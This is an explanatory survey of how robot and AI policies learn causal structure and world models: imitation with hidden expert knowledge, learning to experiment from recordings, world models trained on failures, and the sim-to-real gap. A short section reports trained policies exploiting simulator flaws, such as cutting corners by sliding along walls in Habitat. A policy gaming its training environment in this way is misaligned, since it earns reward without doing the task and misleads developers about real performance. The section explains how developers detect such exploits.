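A different fault arises when the expert knows something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of this expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

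Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will predict a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In the notation of causal theory, the model uses the first of these probabilities where it needs the second:

P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1

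P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The term "do" marks an intervention, an action set from outside that carries no information about where the prize is.

The error can persist over many steps. The researchers simulated a choice between five slot machines. One paid out 75% of the time, and the others each paid out 25% of the time. The expert knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time. A model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a poor machine in two of three 20-round runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain the pattern. Each time the first model picks a machine, it raises its estimate of the probability that the machine is the best, whether or not the machine pays out.

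Language models can make the same error, because they predict each next word from text that includes their own earlier sentences. The paper opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers.

More recordings do not solve the problem, even if they include every possible sequence of events, because they never show what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act during training while an informed expert states the best action at each point. This resembles DAgger, which helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but it addresses a different problem, because even a learner that predicts the expert perfectly can be misled when it lacks the expert's knowledge. The problem disappears when the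 learner can observe whatever the expert knew, and it shrinks when the learner can nearly work this out from its observations. Developers could also build in assumptions about what the expert might have known, but in 2021 the researchers did not know how to do this within their training method.

### Why observation alone leaves effects undetermined

The dashboard light and the boxes are examples of a general result. Suppose a car's recordings show braking 20% of the time, with the light on at exactly those moments. Braking could turn on the light, or the light could make the driver brake. Both explanations predict the same recordings, so no number of recordings can distinguish them. But if someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would still brake 20% of the time under the first explanation and 100% of the time under the second.

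The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes questions about association, such as whether people who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss, from questions about intervention, such as what would happen if the shop doubled the price. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that observational data alone cannot answer the second kind. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) expresses this claim mathematically, stating that without further assumptions, the probabilities of what one observes never determine the results of all possible interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports that Bareinboim and others proved a related theorem in 2022 that covers almost all causal models.

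Watching alone can leave out a lot of information about the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering questions about interventions takes a description whose length grows with n². With ten times as many variables, that description would be about a hundred times as long. This is again a worst case, and it doesn't measure how much is missing from ordinary text or robot recordings.

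Under the theorems, a learner can still use assumptions to settle what the data leave open. Anyone who knows how cars are wired, for example, can reject the second explanation of the light without touching a switch. The theorems also concern data in which nobody intervened. They don't require the learner to intervene itself, and many recordings of people at work show plenty of interventions by others.

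### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to perform successful new experiments by reading about earlier ones.

Their simplest environment had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best action. The learner trained only by imitating recordings of this expert. In every training episode, D had no effect on E, directly or through other variables. The researchers then let the learner act for itself in new episodes where the strongest influence on E was D or another variable acting through D.

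The policy achieved close to the best possible reward. It carried out the experiments, discovered an influence of D on E that was absent from its training data, and used it. Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had been followed by the highest value of E, might have earned some of this reward. But the policy's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched this rule or the three others the researchers checked, two of which used only correlations.

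In a second test there were ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The policy learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations that had not appeared in training. A third environment used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined the reward. The policy had to change objects and pick them up to find out which feature it was. It succeeded on new combinations of features, but learned less readily when its training did not include predicting written explanations of the results.

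The researchers also gave a text version of the third task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the hidden feature was, for example, colour or shape. Chinchilla could handle a new episode in which the hidden feature was texture, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results show that a system can learn how to discover causes without acting during training. No feedback from the policy's own actions changed its weights, so the feedback claim is false for tasks of this kind. The failure claim is also false for them, because the demonstrations came from a near-optimal expert and the policy never practised. Passive training can also teach more than a list of known causes, since the policy found and used a causal link that was new to it.

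The mathematical theorems still hold. The training data recorded an expert's interventions, so someone still had to act to produce it, just as someone had to run the experiments behind the physics a student learns from a book. The policy also had to act after training, and a follow-up test confirmed that observing a new system without intervening was not enough. The policy therefore received consequential feedback, but within a rollout, where the feedback changed its memory and not its weights.

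Ortega and colleagues' problem also remains. In the five-variable task, the expert had no secret knowledge, because the learner watched it find out how the system worked. The equivalent for the two boxes would be an expert who looks inside before choosing, which a learner could copy. Recordings that show how an expert found something out are therefore much more useful to an imitator than recordings that show only what the expert did with the knowledge.

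The tasks were small and simulated, with few possible experiments and more demonstrations than the learner could use. They do not test whether a robot could learn from recordings how to investigate a sticky hinge, or whether it could do so without breaking it. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems with some active training will generally develop more robust causal strategies than purely passive ones.

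### Active and passive kittens

The best-known animal experiment on this question seems to favour action over watching. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around freely, and its movements pulled the other, which rode along and received equivalent visual stimulation, as *Rediscovering Richard Held* describes. Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow step on one side and an apparent deep drop on the other. Only the active kittens showed that they could tell the two sides apart. The passive kittens also had trouble guiding their paws by sight, according to *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* Held and Hein concluded that an animal must move itself to develop visual perception.

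Later researchers have questioned this interpretation. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* presents the objection that the passive kittens may have seen depth well and lacked only practice connecting what they saw to muscle commands. The walking kittens may also have paid more attention to their surroundings. A later team repeated the experiment with two additional groups that did not walk. One group could control a motorized cart, which was meant to increase their attention, and the other sat in a stationary cart. This design can separate the effect of walking from that of attention, but it separates walking from feedback less well, because a kitten that controls its cart still sees the results of its own actions.

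For robots, the objection about muscle commands matters most. A policy has to learn to connect camera images with movements, so a robot in the passive kitten's position would struggle seriously even if its vision were perfect. But a robot that learns from an operator's steering also gets the commands for its own arm, whereas the passive kitten saw only the results of another animal's steps. The passive kitten's position is closer to that of a robot that learns from videos of people. The experiment provides no evidence that failure is necessary, since the active kittens learned by walking around and the procedure didn't require them to fall.

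## World models and whether acting improves them

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model". Earlier robots, such as Shakey and the Cart, mapped their surroundings, planned a route and followed it. They were extremely slow, and the Cart lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun. Brooks's robots continually checked their sensors and reacted to what they detected, without keeping such a map. Brooks reported that his first robot of this kind did better than the Cart on comparable tasks, with much less computation.

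The slogan concerns how a robot should act, not whether it should be trained in the physical world, and Brooks programmed his robots' behaviour himself. He argued separately for using physical robots, because a designer who works only with simulated sensors can assume that noise and imprecise movements won't matter, and a physical robot soon shows that they do. This is a reason to test on physical machines, but the designer learns from the failures rather than the robot.

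Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but argued that there is a limit. *Intelligence without Robots*, another reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for studying complete agents, which would make robots unnecessary for that research. Kirsh's limit might lie in tasks such as hanging a mug. A camera shows the robot where the mug is, but to choose between two grips, the robot needs some estimate of what would happen with each.

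### What a robust agent must have learned

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that a sufficiently capable agent has a model of its environment even if nobody built one into it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a score U that depends on the decision and on the state of the world. Someone then intervenes on the world, and the agent has to decide again under the new conditions. Its regret is the score it loses by deciding less than perfectly:

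regret = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret stays below δ under every intervention in a large set, an observer can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. This model includes which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and they vanish if the agent decides perfectly. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can calculate decisions with low regret.

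A small example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. A program accepts or rejects sealed boxes, each holding a mug. Accepting an intact mug earns 1 point, accepting a cracked one loses 1 point, and rejecting a box earns nothing. If 80% of the mugs are cracked, the program should reject every box. Someone then replaces the mugs in a random share q of the boxes with intact ones and tells the program what q is. Accepting a box is now worth q + (1 − q)(0.2 − 0.8) = 1.6q − 0.6 points on average, so the program should start accepting boxes when q passes 37.5%. An observer who sees it switch at that point can calculate that 80% of the original mugs were cracked, even if the program doesn't store that figure anywhere.

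The theorem has demanding assumptions. The interventions must reach every variable that affects the score, and the agent must have a good policy for each intervention. The best decision must also depend on the conditions, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced tasks. For robotics, the most serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not change the world. Classifying a photograph of a mug meets this condition, but moving the mug does not. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the world.

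Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over many steps. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A goal of depth n requires up to n sub-goals in order, and may offer alternative ways to succeed. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

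|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, at a goal depth n of 51. At n = 201 it is at most √(0.5/180), or about 0.053, so roughly quadrupling the depth halves the bound. An agent with δ = 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best possible one, but the 0.105 bound applies to it at a depth of 451, so even a poor agent must have a good model if its goals are long enough.

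The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, to estimate how likely a mug is to slip when a robot grips its rim, an observer could let the robot aim for either at most k slips or more than k slips in its next 50 grips. A competent robot picks the target it is more likely to hit. As the observer raises k, the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near the expected number of slips, and dividing the value of k at the switch by 50 gives an estimate of P. Longer goals give a more precise estimate because they include more repetitions, just as a larger opinion poll has a smaller error.

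This result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing useful about the value of P. To get a mug's handle over the peg with its next movement, a robot only has to pick the movement most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether two movements succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Avoiding collisions, an early task for Brooks's robots, is close to this kind of problem, which may partly explain why they managed without a model. Brooks also objected mainly to complete, explicit models, while the model in the theorem can be approximate and exist only implicitly in the policy.

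The 2025 theorem's assumptions leave out several things that matter for robustness. It assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and can eventually get from any state to any other, but a robot cannot restore a smashed mug. It also assumes that the probabilities never change, but they do as motors wear. If an accident has a probability of 1%, the permitted error at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 2.1 percentage points, so an agent can meet the standard of competence with a model in which the accident never happens.

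### What the theorems imply about training

Both theorems concern what a capable agent must have learned, however it learned it. Richens and colleagues write that theirs holds "regardless of the details of its training". The agent could have learned the probabilities from a simulator, from recordings or by dropping mugs, or an engineer could have programmed them. The theorems therefore don't show that an agent must fail in the physical world, or even that it must act during training.

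These results do support the weaker requirement that a robust agent have the causal information that purely passive recordings can leave out, as they did for the dashboard light. Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent can adapt to certain changes only if its training data and assumptions determine the causal relations. If determining them requires interventions, someone else can carry them out, as the expert did for the network that learned to experiment by imitation.

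The probabilities in the 2025 theorem cover bad actions as well as good ones, so an agent with sufficiently varied goals must have a rough model of what happens after a poor grip. The agent needs information about failures to have such a model, but it doesn't need to have failed itself.

In both theorems the agent is also told which task or which altered world it faces. Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to find this out themselves. The two robots in our earlier imitation example illustrate the problem, because they need opposite corrections for the same deviation x from the path. A policy that uses only the current x can't be right for both, so it also needs a record of how the deviation behaved earlier.

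Yamin and colleagues prove that the memory must differ between two such cases, and by how much. If the cases are symmetrical and later rewards count fully, their bound simplifies to

difference in memory ≥ 1 − 2ε/(ρg)

where ε is how far the policy's total score may fall short of the best possible, ρ is the lowest probability with which a good policy reaches the ambiguous situation, and g is the least that a wrong action there costs. The difference is 0 if the memory has the same distribution in both cases and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Suppose the situation always arises, a wrong action costs 10 points, and the policy stays within 1 point of the best score. The difference is then at least 0.8, which means that someone who saw only the memory could say which robot it came from at least 90% of the time.

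Telling two cases apart does not require a full model of either. Yamin and colleagues prove that the memory contains the local transition probabilities only by further assuming that it contains enough to predict scores on a wide range of small test goals.

This is the strongest theoretical case for feedback from an agent's own actions, because in this setting nothing else reveals which robot the policy is controlling. But the feedback only has to change the policy's memory, not its weights, and one harmless movement may provide enough.

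### Whether models trained on successes predict failures

Developers who build a world model on purpose need to know which data make it accurate. Many newer models for robots take a camera image and a planned series of movements, and generate video of what the camera should record if the robot carries them out. Developers use these predictions to compare and train policies and to plan movements, and makers of self-driving cars use similar models of traffic. But as *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) points out, robot datasets consist overwhelmingly of successes, so a model trained on them learns from few examples of failure, such as a mug slipping.

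Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested what world models predict when a robot's actions are wrong. They took successful demonstrations and altered the movements from some point onwards, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. They then carried out each altered sequence to see whether it failed. One of the models scores each planned sequence on its expected outcome, and they counted a score above 0.5 as a prediction of success. On a set of simulated tasks, this model predicted success for 79% of 484 sequences that had failed.

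More training on the original data did not help, but training on the altered sequences, both failures and successes, reduced the figure to 30%. Three repetitions of the training gave somewhat weaker results, and the average over all four runs was 38%. A model could achieve this by becoming pessimistic about everything, so Xu and colleagues also measured how often it scored a successful sequence higher than a failed one. This rose from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 74%. The model did become somewhat more pessimistic, wrongly expecting 38% of successful sequences to fail, up from 31%. The benefit carried over weakly to two other groups of tasks and not at all to a third.

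They repeated the test on a physical arm that picks up and puts down a cup, using a different model that generates video. When the model had trained only on successes, its predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure. The number fell to 10 after training that also included 90 physical failures and 24 altered sequences that still succeeded. Three people judged half of the cases without knowing which model had produced which video. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 of 15 videos generated before the extra training and in none generated afterwards.

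Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, found a similar weakness in five other pretrained models. They measured the distance between an object's predicted and true positions, averaged over 16 frames. Copying the first frame, which predicts no movement, gave an error of 9.38 pixels. The best of the five models had an error of 8.40 pixels, and two did worse than the copied frame. The models' videos tended to leave an object near its starting place even when the gripper had pushed or turned it.

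To correct this, Zhao and colleagues produced about 62,000 simulated attempts to grasp 96 objects, shifting the gripper, turning it or closing it at the wrong moment. Training on a selection of these, nearly half of it from failed attempts, reduced one model's error from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels. Two additional training objectives, which made the model concentrate on the points of contact and follow the object's surface, reduced it further to 6.51. Another model, DreamDojo, got worse on the same measure, from 9.57 to 11.81 pixels, but it predicted the gripper's movement better.

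Part of the improvement came from training on any data from that simulator. When Zhao and colleagues trained the first model only on successful holding, its error over the whole test set was 7.70 pixels, already well below 9.07. Replacing half of these examples with attempts in which the gripper closed without securing the object lowered the error to 7.06. The replacement cut the error on such failed contacts by 18% but made predictions of successful holding slightly worse. A model apparently needs examples of both failed and successful contact to learn how objects behave in each case.

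These failures were all simulated, yet the training also improved the model's predictions of real video, including 300 recordings of real failures. This is evidence against the physical claim, at least for prediction, but it is limited because the researchers measured only how closely whole predicted images matched the real ones, and a slipping object may occupy a small part of the image.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that its model, Prophet, was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stopped short of its target or drifted away after contact. These examples show that Prophet can generate believable failures, but not that it can predict which actions will fail. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing predictions with what happened when they carried out the same actions, so the Prophet result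 does not necessarily conflict with the ones above.

Xu and colleagues also compared two sources of failures. One model learned from 140 fresh failures by a policy, and another from 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations. Both had the same number of successes and the same amount of training. On the test sequences, the model trained on the policy's failures scored successes only 0.014 higher than failures on average, while the model trained on altered demonstrations scored them 0.124 higher. A likely reason is that an altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success, so the pair shows what difference the later movements made. However, the test favoured the altered demonstrations, because the researchers had made the test failures with the same kinds of alteration. Still, the comparison shows that failures from a policy's own practice aren't automatically the most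 useful.

### Better predictions without better control

A more accurate world model does not necessarily produce a better robot. In the simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' repaired model completed 96.6% of attempts on average, compared with 96.8% for a model given the same amount of extra training on the original data. Both did slightly worse than the released model, which completed 98.7%. On another simulated benchmark, training on failed grasps roughly quadrupled the gap between the model's scores for original and altered actions. But it reduced successes at opening a drawer from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts, and at closing a double door from 30 to 23.

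In this system a single network predicts the future and chooses the actions, so training it to predict a failed attempt can also train it to produce one. When the researchers kept the failed actions from influencing how the network learned to choose actions, the door task returned to 30 out of 30, but the drawer task reached only 20. Without this change, training longer on the failed grasps brought both tasks nearly back to their original level. Zhao and colleagues did not test control and leave it to future work. To find out whether a learned model helps a robot, researchers have to train a policy with it and run that policy on hardware.

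### Practising inside a generated video

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with reinforcement learning. Its world model had learned from a large collection of recordings of real robots. The policy, a vision-language-action model, first learned by imitation and then practised entirely in generated video. Each rollout started from one image and an instruction. For up to 40 steps, the policy chose movements and the world model generated the resulting frames. GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, then gave the video a reward of 1 if the task looked complete and 0 otherwise.

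For each starting image the policy made eight attempts, and the training compared every attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage takes the place of R − b in the reinforcement rule given earlier. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the successful attempts get an advantage of about 1.6 and the failures about −0.5. The researchers discarded groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because the advantage would be zero. The method therefore relies on failures, though they occur in generated video.

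The researchers tested the policy on a physical arm, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks, and compared it with three alternatives. The first was the original imitation policy. The second received further imitation training on only those of its own generated rollouts that GPT-4o-style judging had marked as successes. The third was trained with reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator with copies of the test scenes.

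| Success on the physical robot | Imitation | Imitation plus generated successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

Averaged over the four tasks, practice in the world model raised success from about 29% to 68%, while practice in SIMPLER raised it to 45%. The policy improved on hardware without failing there first, which counts against the physical claim. However, physical robots still had to produce the recordings used to build the world model. The comparison with SIMPLER is also less exact than it looks in the table, because the policy almost never completed most tasks in SIMPLER at first, and the researchers had to reward partial progress instead.

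Imitating generated successes barely helped. This fits the idea that a policy learns more when it is penalized for failures, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Reinforcement learning kept generating new attempts as the policy changed, while the imitation policy was trained on one fixed batch. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the imitation policy may have copied errors in the generated videos and in the judgements of success.

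They also tested whether real experience improves the world model. They collected about 100 physical rollouts for each of the four tasks, trained the world model further on them and let the policy practise in the updated version, which raised its success at closing the drawer to 95%. But in another experiment, the imitation policy practised in the original world model, starting from images of the four test scenes, and reached 100% on the same task with no new physical rollouts, though its performance on other tasks generally fell. A side-by-side comparison shows that acting in the real world improved the model's videos of a drawer opening, but these results don't establish that the policy needed the improvement.

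*Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* gives more general support for learning from a system's own attempts. A video model that plans a robot's movements was retrained repeatedly on the trajectories it had produced. Its success on new tasks kept rising over several rounds, both in simulation and on two tasks with a physical arm.

### Turning failures into corrections

The clearest evidence that acting improves a learned model comes from *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC) on two physical robots. A recording of a failure shows what the robot did wrong but not what it should have done. DGAC uses a world model to find a better action, rather than asking a human for one as DAgger does.

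The researchers trained three networks on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects: a policy, a network that predicts what follows from an action, and a network that estimates how close a scene is to success. The robot then made about 400 attempts at simple interactions in three hours, and 73% succeeded. The researchers used these attempts to adapt the two predictive networks to the robot's body. The policy also learned from 25 demonstrations of each task.

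Training then continued for two rounds of 20 physical rollouts per task. People reset the scene and recorded whether each rollout had succeeded, but gave no corrections. DGAC used both the successes and the failures to update the predictive networks. For each moment in a failed rollout, it looked for a similar moment in a successful one and used it to propose several alternative actions. The networks predicted where each action would lead, and the most promising one became a new training example for the policy. If no successful moment was similar enough, DGAC proposed no alternatives.

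Average success rose from 40% to 81% over seven tasks, including putting socks in a drawer and taking a drink from a microwave. On the five tasks with a mobile robot, it rose from 41% to 76% after one round and 85% after two. Training on the same rollouts without the corrections reached only 63%. Most of the benefit of the failures therefore depended on a model that could supply the corrections.

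Chen and colleagues also tested the corrections directly by restoring 30 failed scenes by hand and carrying out actions that the networks had ranked differently. The top-ranked action led to recovery in 19 cases, the middle-ranked in 10 and the lowest-ranked in one. The ranking also mattered for training, since the policy succeeded 52% of the time when it learned from randomly chosen proposals, compared with 63% when it had no corrections.

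The system was also tested with parts of its training data removed or replaced. Without the 400 initial robot attempts, success on the five tasks fell from 85% to 65%, and with half of them it was 79%. Without the human videos it was 52%. Replacing the videos with the same amount of recordings of operators steering robots gave 61%, perhaps because the human videos covered more kinds of objects and rooms. The robot's own experience clearly helped, but it added to a model that had learned a great deal by watching.

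These experiments measure the final policy, so they don't show how much the robot's attempts improved the predictions. They also don't separate the successful attempts from the failed ones, or compare physical failures with simulated ones. They support the view that feedback from a robot's own actions is useful with 2026 models, but they don't show that the failures had to be physical.

DGAC also worked best when the robot had nearly succeeded. Chen and colleagues examined 37 failed rollouts. In 14, the robot had strayed by less than about 3 centimetres, and DGAC produced usable corrections for 55% of the moments after the error. In the 15 with larger deviations, it did so for 24%, because fewer of those moments resembled anything in a successful rollout. In the remaining 8, the scene had changed so much that no action could complete the task. DGAC should have proposed no corrections there,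 but for 18% of the moments its corrections passed every check and were used to train the policy.

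## Why policies trained in simulation fail on real machines

A policy can practise in a simulator for thousands of simulated hours without breaking anything, but it learns what happens in the simulator. If the simulated mug handle slides over its peg more easily than the real one, the policy may learn to push too gently. The sim-to-real gap measures what such errors cost. For a policy π, it is the difference between the expected return in simulation, Jₛ, and on the real machine, Jᵣ:

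gap(π) = |Jₛ(π) − Jᵣ(π)|

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for hanging a mug and 0 for any other result, with no discount for time. If its policy succeeds in 90% of simulated rollouts and 60% of physical ones, the gap in average reward is 0.3. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this gap from the inaccuracy of the simulator itself, since a policy that grips firmly may succeed even if the simulated friction is wrong.

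### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is a major source of error in tasks like hanging a mug. When two surfaces touch, they deform, their friction changes with speed, and they may stick, slip or separate. Simulators save time by treating contact as a few points with a simple friction rule. MuJoCo, a widely used physics program, also lets objects sink into each other slightly, which makes the calculation smoother. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that this is harmless in many tasks, but that in a tight fit it can let a simulated part slide into place where the real one would jam.

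Most robot simulators also assume that objects are rigid, which is wrong for cloth, cables and food, and slightly wrong for the robot's own arm, which bends under load. Newer methods can stop simulated soft objects from passing through each other, but someone still has to measure how stiff a particular sponge is before the simulated forces can be trusted.

Motors cause trouble because many simulators assume that they carry out commands perfectly and at once. Real motors respond late, gears have play in them, and a draining battery reduces the available force. The manufacturer's control software may also filter commands in ways that the robot's owner can't inspect. A short calculation shows how much a delay can matter. With x again as a robot's deviation from its path and u as its correction, suppose that in the simulator

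next x = x + u

In simulation, the policy u = −x removes any deviation x in one step. If the physical motor carries out each command one step late, a deviation of 1 becomes 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on, and the robot swings from side to side forever.

Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. Real depth cameras lose data on shiny surfaces, and their errors depend on distance, lighting and movement, whereas many simulators add random noise of a fixed size. Simulated rooms often have simpler textures and lighting than real ones, so a policy that uses colour images may fail to recognize a real object. Developers can avoid some of these failures by giving the policy depth measurements instead of colour images.

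Other errors come from things nobody put in the simulator, such as worn parts, a hot motor, debris on the floor or a person who behaves unpredictably. The simulator's definition of success can also be wrong. For example, a simulator may count a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if the real part would fall out.

### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training searches for the policy with the highest simulated return, so it favours policies that exploit errors in the simulator. Suppose one policy hangs the mug properly in 80% of rollouts, and another pushes the handle through the peg, which a faulty simulator allows every time. Training will select the second policy, which never works on a physical rack. A longer search is more likely to find such a fault.

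Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found policies exploiting a flaw in Habitat, a simulator for robots that navigate indoors. A simulated robot that hit a wall could slide along it, while the physical robot stopped. Policies learned to use the sliding to cut corners through space that a robot couldn't cross, and some of their paths were shorter than the shortest legal path. The paper also cites other researchers' examples, including simulated creatures that evolved to be tall and fall over instead of walking.

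*Physical AI* suggests an easy check. Developers can replay successful rollouts with smaller time steps, stricter numerical settings or slightly different contact properties, and discard any behaviour that stops working. This can expose behaviours that work only because of rounding errors. The check is less useful when the simulator leaves out a physical effect, since a more precise calculation would still not include it.

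### How much a small error can cost

A result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the damage from an inaccurate simulator. Suppose the simulator calculates rewards correctly, on a scale from 0 to Rmax, but has slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. The total variation, e, is the largest error in the probability of any event. If a gripped mug slips with probability 0.001 at each step in reality and never in the simulator, e is 0.001. When rewards are exact, the version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) becomes

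|Jₛ(π) − Jᵣ(π)| ≤ γ · e · Rmax / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, e = 0.001 and Rmax = 1, the limit is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. A policy that earned the full reward at every step would have a return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so an error of one in a thousand can cost about a tenth of the possible return.

The formula contains a square because the calculation multiplies by 100 twice. With γ = 0.99, all present and future steps together count as much as 100 undiscounted ones. At each step, reality has a 0.001 chance of departing from the simulation, and a departure can eliminate all later reward, which is worth up to 100. Multiplying these gives 100 × 0.001 × 100 = 10. The extra factor γ appears because a departure affects rewards only from the next step onwards.

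This calculation overcounts, because a rollout that has already lost everything can't lose it again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct for this and prove an exact worst case. For Rmax = 1 it is

1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − e))

which comes to 9.0 in the example. The correction matters more for larger errors. If e is 0.02, the older formula allows a loss of 198 from a possible 100, and the new one allows 66. The worst case is a system that earns full reward in one version of the world and, in the other, has a chance e at each step of falling into a state that earns nothing ever again. A robot comes close to this if its simulator omits a rare accident that would destroy it.

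Training in an inaccurate simulator can also lead to the wrong choice of policy. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the best policy for the real system by at most twice the bound, or about 18 in this example.

Real losses are often much smaller, mainly because most errors aren't permanent. If a mug slips by a millimetre, the next camera image shows it and the policy can tighten its grip. The lemma also assumes that every situation has the largest error, although only the situations the policy encounters affect its return. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator. If the error is 0.001 in a tenth of those situations and zero in the rest, this version limits the loss to about 2.

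For physical movement, the lemma can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a simulator predicts that a mug will stop after sliding 10.0 centimetres, but the real mug always stops after 10.1. The simulator gives the true outcome a probability of zero, so e is 1, its maximum, and the lemma rules out almost no loss. The difference would hardly affect a policy that tracks the mug. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees must come from changing what a learned simulator is trained to get right, since the lemma can hardly be improved. Aljalbout and colleagues describe results that fit this view, in which a model that was accurate near successful behaviour led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere.

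### Making the simulator more accurate

System identification means measuring the physical machine and adjusting the simulator to match. Engineers send the same commands to both, compare the movements and change the simulator's settings until they agree. In the earlier example, suppose the motor has no delay but has an unknown strength k:

next x = x + ku

One test command is enough to calculate k, but a real robot has many unknowns like it, and finding them takes time on the robot and well-chosen experiments. Engineers can't learn much about how fast a motor responds from slow movements, or about friction from a grip that never slips. A weak motor with a light load can also move almost exactly like a strong motor with a heavy one, so a simulator can match every recording and still predict the wrong motion when the load changes.

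System identification fails when the simulator lacks the relevant mechanism. *Physical AI* describes hypothetical robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the drawers keep sticking, but the simulated robot opens its copy easily. Engineers measure the forces and discover a soft-close damper, which the simulated drawer lacks and no friction setting could reproduce. Once they add a damper to the simulator, the policy can practise on many variations of it. The policy therefore learns to handle the damper from simulated attempts, although the engineers discovered it through a physical failure.

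Learned actuator models replace the simulator's idealized motor with a neural network. Engineers record a physical motor's commands, movements and forces, then train the network to predict the force from recent commands and movements. The network can then reproduce delays and friction that would be hard to describe with equations. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports serious difficulty with the sim-to-real gap when training a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot to walk in simulation, until such a network was added. The network's predictions may be poor at speeds or loads that the recordings don't cover.

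Residual correction keeps the existing simulator and trains a network to correct its errors. The network may adjust the simulator's predictions or the commands that go into it. In the ASAP method, a physical humanoid robot first performs movements that its policy learned in simulation. A network then learns how to change each simulated command so that the simulated body moves as the physical one did, and the policy trains further in the corrected simulator. *Physical AI* reports that, in tests with a Unitree G1 humanoid, ASAP reproduced agile movements more accurately than system identification or domain randomization did. But a correction can match the robot's recorded movements for the wrong reason. If a badly calibrated sensor caused the mismatch, the network may learn to compensate through the motors, and the compensation will be wrong for other movements.

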